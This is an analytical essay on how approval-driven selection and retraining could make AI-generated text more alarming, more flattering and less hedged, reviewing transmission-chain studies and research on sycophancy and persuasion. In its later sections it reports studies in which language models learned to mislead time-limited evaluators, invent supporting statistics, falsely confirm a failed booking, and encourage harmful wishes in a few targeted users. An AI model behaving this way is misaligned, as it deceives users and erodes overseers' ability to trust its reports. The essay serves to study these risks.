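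They then looked for the same imbalance in culture at large. Seven coders judged whether each of 220 popular urban legends described a hazard, a benefit or both. They found hazards in 78 per cent of their judgements and benefits in 24 per cent. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62 and 42 per cent. The researchers chose legends and supernatural beliefs because facts do little to constrain them. Readers who cannot check a health claim are in a similar position. But without a record of the legends that failed to spread, these counts cannot show whether hazard stories spread better or people simply make up more of them.

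### Threat or mere negativity

Researchers can make that distinction with transmission chains, because they choose the original story. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) ran 92 chains of four people each, using a story with positive, negative and ambiguous events. More of the negative events survived than the positive ones, and people interpreted the ambiguous events more negatively with each retelling. In chains that kept more of the negative events, people also tended to interpret the ambiguous ones more negatively, which suggests a common cause.

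The researchers used videos to raise anxiety in some participants and lower it in others. They had expected anxious people to show the bias more strongly, but found no difference. This would mean that the bias can operate in the selection loop without a frightened public or a crisis.

A negative event can be a danger, an insult or a disappointment, and the error-cost argument applies most directly to danger. Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer tried to isolate the effect of danger in *Origins of sinister rumors* (2018). As ACSH, an American science advocacy organisation, describes their design, participants read eight sentences about a product such as hair dye, running shoes or acne medication. Two sentences described a physical risk, two described a harmless fault, and four were neutral. Twenty-five people each chose seven sentences to pass on, the next 25 chose six of those seven, and so on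 for five steps. Participants could not reword the sentences and did not need to remember them, so the experiment measured selection almost on its own.

Risks survived better than faults and much better than neutral sentences, even when the text called the risk rare or put it at 2 per cent. Another version added positive statements that were true "almost always" or 95 per cent of the time, and these came a close second to the unlikely risks. When asked what they wanted to know more about, participants chose the unlikely threats 63 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for faults and 34 per cent for likely benefits. According to the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) quotes, a general bias towards negativity or emotion does not explain the preference.

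If readers chose texts in the same ratio, a summary that mentions a threat would have about 1.7 times the weight of one that mentions only a fault. Under the retraining rule, alarming summaries would then grow from 5 per cent of output to half in about six rounds. Interest in one sentence about hair dye is a poor substitute for real choices among whole texts, so the figure shows only that a preference as large as the one seen in the laboratory would matter if it carried over to those choices.

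People may pass on information about threats partly to improve their reputation. In five studies reported in *Threat-related information suggests competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015), participants tended to judge a source more knowledgeable than another when only that source mentioned a danger. Similarly, a rater who compares two chatbot answers about a medicine may think the one with more warnings is better informed, even if the extra warnings are unfounded.

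Acerbi later tested negativity and threat separately, using 60 short chains for each version of each story. When people retold a story, they retained more of it if its altered detail was negative, and also if it was threatening. When he asked people whether they would share the story as it stood, only the effect of negativity held.

### How messages about real risks change

None of these experiments used a subject on which the public gets mixed evidence, as it does on most foods, medicines and technologies. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) examined how people pass on information about triclosan, a common antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google's results. That person then discussed triclosan freely with a second,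 who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people.

The researchers divided the conversations into 61 possible units of information and tracked each one. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the second position and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. The chains also became less alike. At the first position, about half the units in one chain's message were missing from another's, and by the tenth position 87 per cent were. Speakers in one chain ended up talking about breastfeeding, and those in another about Greenpeace protests.

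The slant of the messages was more consistent than their content. Negative and positive statements both became rarer, but positive ones disappeared faster. According to the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth person made about 24 per cent as many negative statements as the first and about 11 per cent as many positive ones. A message that began with equal numbers of each would end up more than two-thirds negative. It would contain fewer warnings than the original but sound more alarming, because it would have lost a larger share of its reassurances.

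Differences between participants complicate the view that alarming messages have an inherent advantage. Most people made the message more negative, but some made it more positive, and those who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more negative message. Listeners moved almost halfway from their earlier opinion towards the slant of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues simulated these two tendencies over 50 steps. Messages usually became either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, depending on the chain members' initial opinions and the slant of the first message. A neutral message in a neutral population could become either by chance.

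Hardly any participants in the experiment had heard of triclosan, but they started out worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, with an average concern of about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same mechanism would therefore build up false reassurance about something an audience considers harmless. A selection loop might exaggerate the danger of food additives and play down the danger of sunbathing, which the researchers mention as a risk the public underrates.

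Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared a dreaded subject with a less worrying one. Seven chains of people passed on written messages about nuclear power, and seven passed on messages about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Across all positions in the chains, 74 per cent of the evaluative statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65 per cent of those about additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the additive chains.

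Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread speeds up the shift toward negativity, but their data better establish that negativity was higher overall for nuclear power than that it rose faster. A direct test found no significant difference in how the two subjects changed from one position to the next, which is unsurprising with seven chains on each.

To test a remedy, the experiment also split each chain into two branches after the fifth person. The sixth person received only the fifth person's message in one branch, but also received the four original documents in the other. Seeing the originals cut the rate of distorted statements from 61 to 20 per cent, and the sixth person added many more new statements. For nuclear power, however, the negative share stayed well above that of the first message and did not differ significantly from the share in the branch without the documents.

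Hills told Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* that information becomes harder to correct the more people share it. That holds for the slant in this experiment, but the originals did correct many factual errors. A text can mislead through its balance of accurate statements, so fact-checking each sentence would miss part of the damage. The result for slant comes from just seven pairs of messages, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the originals.

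Participants who knew more about the subject before the experiment passed on a smaller share of negative statements, although the effect was clear only for food additives. They also changed their own opinions less.

### Disgust and other strong emotions

A story can spread because it provokes a strong feeling, even when it warns of nothing the listener is likely to encounter. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) called this emotional selection and tested it with disgust, because few would expect people to seek it out. Among 112 urban legends rated by students, those that provoked more disgust were more likely to be passed on, after the researchers controlled for plausibility, usefulness and story quality. Plausibility also helped, with a slightly larger effect than disgust.

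The researchers then wrote three versions of each of 12 legends, varying how disgusting they were, and gave each of 42 students only one level of disgust. In the mildest version of one story, a man smells something odd and finds a dead rat in his soda before drinking. In the middle version he drinks the soda first, and in the strongest he also swallows pieces of the rat. On a seven-point scale of willingness to pass a story on, the middle versions scored almost the same as the mild ones, and the strongest scored 0.71 points higher. Students also rated the strongest versions as the least plausible, so they preferred the versions they believed less, which is the pattern a selection loop would need to accumulate falsehood.

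Heath and colleagues could barely make half of the stories any more disgusting, which they offer as anecdotal evidence that retelling had already pushed those legends close to the limit. In a third study, they counted how many of ten legend websites carried each of 76 disgusting stories. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with vermin or eating something contaminated, raised a story's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20 per cent.

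Later tests of disgust have had mixed results. Acerbi reports that Eriksson and Coultas found an advantage for disgusting stories in all three phases of transmission they tested, but he found none in his own transmission chains. The contaminated toilets in his hospital story did not help it survive, possibly because both versions described an infectious disease. The bias may also vary between countries; *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information* (2016) notes that earlier research had established it among Americans.

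Heath and colleagues' theory covers both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. A chain letter that promised $1,000 from Bill Gates spread widely in the late 1990s. Heath had earlier found that people passed on exaggeratedly good news about pleasant subjects and exaggeratedly bad news about unpleasant ones. If strength of feeling matters more than its direction, a selection loop would accumulate hopeful falsehoods, such as miracle cures, as well as alarming ones, such as deadly breakfasts.

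Some evidence goes against both ideas. In the first online study reported in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (van Leeuwen et al., 2018), Americans more often chose to pass on short texts that were positive and calm. The evidence that negative content spreads better is therefore stronger than the evidence that disgusting content does, and it is stronger for retelling a text than for deciding whether to pass it on.

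### Which falsehoods would build up

A bias towards alarm could produce four kinds of distortion, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The experiments address three processes: the survival of existing content, the reinterpretation of unclear content and the invention of new content.

The best-supported prediction is that texts will lose their mentions of benefits. In both the triclosan conversations and the story that Bebbington and colleagues used, statements about benefits were lost as the information was passed on. A model that learned from such texts could describe a vaccine's side effects accurately but leave out the disease it prevents. Blaine and Boyer's results suggest a limit, since positive statements survived almost as well as threats when the text presented the benefit as nearly certain.

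Hostile readings of ambiguous acts would come from reinterpretation, as when an official who declines to comment becomes one who is hiding something. This requires people to resolve ambiguity in a negative direction, as they did in the chains of Bebbington and colleagues. Some ambiguous events also acquired positive readings, as a commenter observed in a discussion on Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017). Retelling thus removes ambiguity, more often than not by making the reading more negative.

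An invented hazard appears when someone adds a danger that the source did not contain, and people in chains do add material. In the typical triclosan chain, participants introduced seven new units, two of which were among the five that remained at the end. Jagiello and Hills also found many new statements at each step. Neither study reports whether the additions were more alarming than the material they joined, so the experiments show that people invent material but not that they tend to invent dangers.

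The evidence that alarming falsehoods accumulate is mainly historical. Heath and colleagues recount a rumour from the Detroit race riots of 1943 that at first described an assault on a white woman. In later versions, the attacker also killed her and threw her baby into the river. Black residents heard a matching story with white attackers. Another rumour held that strangers put razor blades in children's Halloween sweets, and in a 1985 poll, 60 per cent of American parents feared for their children. The sociologist Joel Best checked every reported incident since 1958 and found that a large majority were hoaxes and a few had caused minor cuts.

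People may also leave out their doubts when they retell such stories. Management Issues' *Heard it through the grapevine* describes a chain experiment in which people passed on a rumour that a restaurant put worm meat in its burgers, but not their uncertainty about it.

The prediction that casualty and risk figures will become inflated is the least tested. None of these experiments followed a number along a chain to see whether it grew. Blaine and Boyer's participants kept choosing threats with a stated probability of 2 per cent, which suggests that the size of a risk matters little to its appeal, but they could not change the figure. In the study of 12 legends, students preferred exaggerated versions that the researchers had written. By analogy, an audience might choose the larger of two death tolls, but a writer or a model would first have to supply the exaggerated one.

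### Short stories and short chains

Critics object that most chains use brief fictional stories and end after three or four people. In the Cognition and Culture discussion of Bebbington and colleagues' paper, Piers Kelly points out that a fictional story has no plot if nothing goes wrong, so a person who retells it has a good reason to keep the problems. A true report can be worth hearing even if it is dull. Kelly asks what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true.

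Other experiments partly address his objection by showing that the bias does not depend on fiction, although fiction may strengthen it. Participants in the triclosan and nuclear power chains received real articles about real risks and still passed on a more negative picture. Fessler and colleagues presented their statements as news, and Blaine and Boyer's product descriptions had no plot. In the triclosan experiment, however, people told to discuss a controversial chemical may have assumed that they were meant to discuss its dangers.

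A more serious difficulty is that the chains are short. Acerbi notes that researchers generally consider three steps enough to reveal a content bias, but predicting the bias's long-term effect is harder. In the triclosan chains, the ratio of negative to positive statements doubled by about the eighth person. If the fitted curves continued beyond the tenth person, the ratio would not double again until about the 59th, whereas a constant advantage like the one in the retraining rule would have doubled it again by about the 15th.

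The triclosan messages lost most of their content in the first two handovers, when people condensed 18 minutes of reading into a conversation, and little remained to lose after that. Losses in a selection loop may not slow down in the same way, because the loop repeats that early stage each time somebody asks a model to condense a long, balanced report of a new study into a few sentences. Experiments on models are needed to determine whether they drop reassuring information at that step, as people do.

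## The view that flattering and persuasive falsehoods accumulate

Suppose two people ask a chatbot about the heart study. One says he has eaten bacon every morning for thirty years and feels fine, and the other says she gave up processed meat because it is poison. A model that has learned to win approval would send him the comforting draft and her the alarming one about bacon. If audiences mainly favoured alarm, only her answer would spread. On the view that flattering and persuasive falsehoods accumulate, both would spread, because each confirms what its reader already believes and neither reader can easily check it, so the emotional tone would vary with the audience.

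The view rests on two tendencies. The first is *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The second is persuasion, in which a model learns to convince users who had no existing opinion to flatter, by using confident wording and apparent evidence.

### How approval parts from accuracy

Experts with unlimited time could judge whether an answer is correct, but they cost too much to use at scale, so preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on ordinary raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out that the reward model inherits these raters' weaknesses. They cite research in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or long.

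These habits are often sensible, because people who sound sure are often well informed and a long answer usually contains more than a short one. But a language model can produce a long, confident answer without the knowledge that normally goes with it.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much checking would prevent this. Suppose one answer makes three true claims, and another makes ten, of which three are invented. Raters prefer the longer answer unless they catch an invention, and they have a 10 per cent chance of checking each claim. They miss all three inventions, and so choose the partly invented answer, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 per cent of the time. That answer would lose most comparisons only if raters checked more than a fifth of its claims.

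### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Much of the research on sycophancy builds on a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found it in five AI assistants. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they also analysed comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected from human raters, and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. However, Wen and colleagues note that the human part of the study used a model explicitly instructed to deceive, so it showed that people can fall for such answers, but not that ordinary training produces them.

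On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in its commercial chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the earlier version the next day. Fuelling a user's anger is as sycophantic as flattery, so the episode fits the prediction that tone follows the audience.

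The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

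Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and sided with the users.

Measurements from the same period show that the problem extended beyond one update. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases across medical and mathematical questions. That figure includes cases where the model gave way to a user who was right. In 14.7 per cent of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes another study, which compared 11 models with people. On average, the models protected the user's self-image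 45 percentage points more often than people did, and in 48 per cent of cases they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more, considered them less biased and were more willing to use them again. The participants' attitudes also became more extreme and more certain.

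### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Agreement is a distortion only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They did this for three collections of human comparisons.

In Anthropic's collection, paid crowdworkers asked to choose the more helpful answer preferred the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. The rest were ties. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models, the figures were 28.4 and 19.8 per cent. The more agreeable answer won about 1.4 times as often as it lost in both collections. In Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the ratio was only 1.1.

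If these ratios carried over to the retraining rule as weights, even the smaller one could compound. However, much of the preference for agreeable answers came from cases in which the user was right. The collections differ most where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, more agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a 3.4-point advantage among Anthropic's crowdworkers and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. They add that a model could still learn to associate agreement with reward in general from cases where agreement was appropriate.

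A model may also flatter more without further training. When the researchers placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The man who mentions his thirty years of bacon gives the model a small profile of this kind.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before learning to act as assistants, the models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72 per cent of the time when given two options. After the next stage, in which models imitate example answers, sycophancy scores had reached at least 92 per cent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an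 average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase came from a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers and involves no audience.

These results make ratings a less likely main cause, but they do not rule out a selection loop. Example answers can also pass on an audience's preferences. OpenAI says its examples come from people and from existing models. If users' approval shaped those models, a new model can pick up the same habits by imitating their answers. Yang and colleagues found that the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were all used in the imitation stage, but they did not trace whether audience selection had shaped that text.

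### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models learn from texts that win over an audience of many people rather than one user in a private chat. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

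For each task, a model wrote competing messages about 1,024 items. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people based on short biographies, who compared two messages at a time, gave their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the writing model on the messages that won a majority, going through the data once. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages about 1,024 new items for several kinds of harmful content.

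Training generally made the messages more successful. Qwen's social media posts gained the most, winning 57.5 per cent of contests against posts from the untrained model. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged. "Winners" means training on the winning messages, and "+ thoughts" means training on the audience's thoughts as well.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen, winners | Qwen, + thoughts | Llama before | Llama, winners | Llama, + thoughts |
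|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

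The best-known result, a 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts to 49 in 1,024. With the same audience, Llama's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, or from about 80 posts to 57. The two rates moved closer together, but Llama's remained higher.

"Disinformation" here means only numbers and other quantitative claims that GPT-4o found to be missing from the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The test would catch that change, but it would miss the invented doctors in the bacon draft because the draft gives no number for them.

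The paper's abstract also needs careful reading because it pairs results from different models. It sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of Llama. The version with that gain in sales had a 5.7 per cent rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language.

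The experiment resembles one round of the selection loop with two candidates, in which an ideal learner could at most double the share of any kind of text. Training on winning posts alone multiplied Qwen's disinformation rate by 2.4. Chance could explain the excess, since so few posts contained disinformation at the start. Otherwise, the model must have learned a general habit of adding figures, which would be transformation on top of selection.

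The audience and the judge were both OpenAI models, so the results could partly reflect tastes that human readers do not share. To check this, El and Zou compared GPT-4o's judgements with human labels on 100 messages and found good agreement, although GPT-4o missed some unsafe encouragement. They also asked human buyers to choose between sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with the audience's thoughts. The buyers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56 per cent).

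That test is evidence that simulated approval carries over to people, but it is weaker evidence that people reward falsehood. Misrepresentation in that version had risen only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, so most of the pitches' added appeal must have come from something else.

A second simulated audience, with demographic profiles instead of biographies, gave weaker results. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose by averages of 19 and 18 per cent relative to their starting rates. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence for overstated sales claims is therefore more consistent than the evidence for invented figures, though the absolute increases in misrepresentation were all small.

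### Raters who cannot check the facts

The simulated audience in that experiment chose between messages without comparing them with the source. Wen and colleagues studied human evaluators who had the source but too little time. One language model answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and another wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

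After preference training, evaluators approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate. Approval of answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on which of two reward models was used in training, and approval of programs rose by 14.3 points. Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with the other. For faulty programs, the share rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

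The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the evidence it invented fit its argument better. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious flaw in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable, which kept the model from learning to answer correctly. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could not measure whether its answers were correct.

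Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two question-answering set-ups and switched to a newer model that could read a whole passage. Accuracy then rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the original experiment overstates how much ordinary preference training leads models to mislead people.

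The flawed set-up still resembles part of the selection loop. A reader who clicks on a summary without opening the study is like the reward model that never saw the passage, and a model that writes from memory is like the model that saw only a fragment. Persuasive fabrications should therefore accumulate most where the writing model lacks the source and readers do not look for it.

Users may also approve of an answer because they cannot see what the model has done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking software failed and the users did not see the error. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the problem. The model learned to claim that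 the booking had succeeded or to discourage the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the false confirmations stopped but the discouragement remained.

In another task, the model learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged users' harmful wishes. When only 2 per cent of the simulated patients rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those patients and gave the others appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no increase.

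The study is weak evidence of how many real people reward such behaviour, because language models played the users and the researchers designed situations in which bad answers could earn good ratings. But it shows that a small minority of users can be enough to train a model to behave this way. The problem would barely show in an average over all users or in published text, because the worst answers go to a few people in private.

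### More claims and lower accuracy

Flattery works best on people who already have an opinion, whereas studies of persuasion measure whether a model can change one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after the conversation. The researchers then used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess the accuracy of 466,769 claims the 19 models had made.

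Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion more than moral appeals, storytelling or any other strategy tested. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to provide facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

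Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. A plausible reason is that a model asked for 25 supporting facts soon runs out of those it can state reliably. The listener hears a more detailed argument and has more claims to check in the same few minutes.

The study also compared two ways of selecting for persuasiveness. Training open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect (0.26 points). Using a reward model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn moved opinion by a further 2.3 points. The selection loop depends on models learning from text that succeeded before, and that step had little effect here. A writer could still benefit from selection by generating a dozen drafts and posting the most convincing one, even if no later model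 learns from it.

For models that large developers had already trained extensively, choosing among candidate replies added only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the gain was small because these models' replies vary less. Tailoring arguments to the individual added about 0.4 points. Persuasion thus depended more on how much evidence a reply appeared to contain than on how well it matched the listener, whereas sycophancy depends on knowing what the listener thinks.

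A follow-up study with newer models, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It compared AI systems with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. The AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

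### What readers would get more of

If audiences select the AI text they approve of, confirmation of existing beliefs should increase first where the model has information about what the user thinks. A chatbot can reassure a user who eats bacon and alarm one who has given up meat. A public page shows every reader the same text, so it would have to confirm what most of its readers believe. There is strong evidence that models give way to users, but the evidence that raters want this when the user is wrong varies with the raters studied.

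Inflated praise is harder to detect because it often contradicts no fact. If a model calls a weak business plan excellent, the user may have no independent standard for judging the plan. A later model that learns from many such answers would call ordinary plans excellent, and readers would learn less about a plan's quality from the word. The GPT-4o episode and the finding on users' self-image both support this prediction.

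Audiences can in principle check overstated product claims, but they rarely can when choosing. In El and Zou's experiment, the untrained model wrote about a watch case without naming its material. After training on winning pitches, it used the phrase "high-quality materials". The version also trained on the audience's thoughts described soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

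Any of these claims could come with fabricated supporting detail. A draft about the heart study, for example, might cite an invented follow-up trial with 40,000 participants. The editor who deleted the bacon draft for its absurd opening might well keep this detail because it looks like careful reporting. Inventions are harder to notice in a sober tone, so they could accumulate even when readers dislike sensational text.

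### When misled users find out

One objection is that people stop using a product that misleads them, so a company has good reason to correct it. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days of starting its release, after monitoring that included user feedback. But users in the earlier trial had seemed to like the same model. People may enjoy each flattering answer and object only once they recognise the pattern.

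People discover other falsehoods only later. A traveller with a false booking confirmation finds out on arrival, long after clicking thumbs-up. A buyer learns that the watch case is not silicone when the parcel arrives. If the seller counts returns as well as sales, returns can lower the reward, but El and Zou's simulated buyers never received anything. El and Zou suggest that real users, who have outside knowledge, might penalise invented claims.

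The bacon-eater may never find out whether the comforting draft was wrong. Even if processed meat caused the whole difference in the heart study, it would harm 2 of every 1,000 daily meat-eaters, in addition to the 10 who would have become ill anyway. Those two could not tell from experience that meat had caused their illness. Almost everyone who received the draft would remain healthy and could reasonably think it had been good advice.

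Even when users do discover a falsehood and leave, their departure may also fail to correct the model. Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot, and 100 of them discover that it has misled them and leave. The next ratings come from the other 900, who have not noticed or do not mind. The earlier thumbs-up clicks stay in the training data unless the developer counts each departure against the answers that caused it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help the traveller and the buyer, but the bacon-eater would probably still be satisfied.

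## The view that text loses its caveats, sources and variety

A flattering model would give the bacon-eater and the woman who avoids processed meat opposite answers about the heart study, but both answers would probably omit that the daily meat-eaters smoked more. On a third view, such omissions are the main distortion in the selection loop, and they come more from how models rewrite text than from what audiences prefer. A model that condenses a report keeps the subject and the main claim but drops the hedges, the less common opinions and the names of the people who made each claim. The result is bland and contains few sensational fabrications.

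Omissions are also harder to correct than inventions. A later model can sometimes recognise and remove an absurd claim, but it cannot restore a missing caveat if it has been given only the shortened text.

### Why learners drift towards their own expectations

In *iterated learning*, each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where this process leads if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data. It then sees data, updates those probabilities, picks a hypothesis and uses it to produce data for the next learner. In the original model, the hypotheses are languages and the data are utterances, but the hypotheses could equally be styles of summary, with the summaries as data.

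If learners pick each hypothesis as often as they believe it to be true, the chain converges on their shared prior. To see why, suppose that a learner holds each hypothesis h with exactly its prior probability, p(h). The probability that it passes on data d is then

p(d) = sum over h of p(d | h) × p(h)

where p(d | h) is the probability that hypothesis h produces those data. The next learner picks hypothesis g with probability p(g | d), so

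chance of g = sum over d of p(g | d) × p(d) = sum over d of p(g and d) = p(g)

The prior therefore passes unchanged from one learner to the next. By a standard theorem, the chain converges to this distribution from any starting point, as long as it cannot get permanently stuck on one hypothesis, so the original data eventually have no influence.

For example, suppose every model starts from the assumption that 80 per cent of writers have a bare style, with a caveat in 30 per cent of their summaries, and 20 per cent have a careful style, with a caveat in 90 per cent. Each model is given one summary by the previous writer. If the summary has a caveat, the probability that its writer is careful is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 43 per cent. If it has none, the probability is 3 per cent. The model then picks its own style at random, using that probability for the careful style. If the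 first writer is careful, the probability that the next one is careful is 39 per cent. It falls to 24 per cent after two steps and 21 per cent after three, and settles at 20 per cent.

More evidence slows this drift but does not change its end point. If each model learns from ten summaries by its predecessor, the probability of the careful style is still 68 per cent after ten steps, but it falls to 26 per cent after fifty and eventually approaches the same 20 per cent.

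A learner with its own expectations, unlike the ideal learner in the retraining rule, changes the text even if readers have no preference. *Model 16*, an online tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, describes priors as innate, "cognitively attractive" or culturally acquired expectations. In cultural attraction theory's terms, a strong prior acts as a factor of attraction.

Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis can move further than the prior suggests. In the example with one summary, they would adopt the bare style even after seeing a caveat, because the careful style would be only 43 per cent probable, and the careful style would disappear in a single step. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome for such learners also depends on how much information each one receives.

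Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the theory to language models. They assume that a model settles on the most probable interpretation of its examples, and prove that a long enough chain then concentrates on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. In one test, a model imitated 20 acronyms, and its output supplied the examples for the next round. Models tend to produce common words, and the chains exaggerated this tendency. When 4 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose from 20 to 94 per cent. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms kept the share at 50 per cent or below, whatever the starting mixture.

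The theory predicts that a model's habits will come to dominate, but not that the model will tend to leave things out. Ren and colleagues also trained a small model repeatedly on its own answers, using another model to judge which were more helpful, and the answers became longer. Only experiments on retelling can show what models tend to leave out.

### One news story, a hundred retellings

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. The researchers passed each text through 100 separate chains, each made up of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model. Each copy saw only the previous copy's message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. At the end of each chain, another copy rewrote the text for a human reader.

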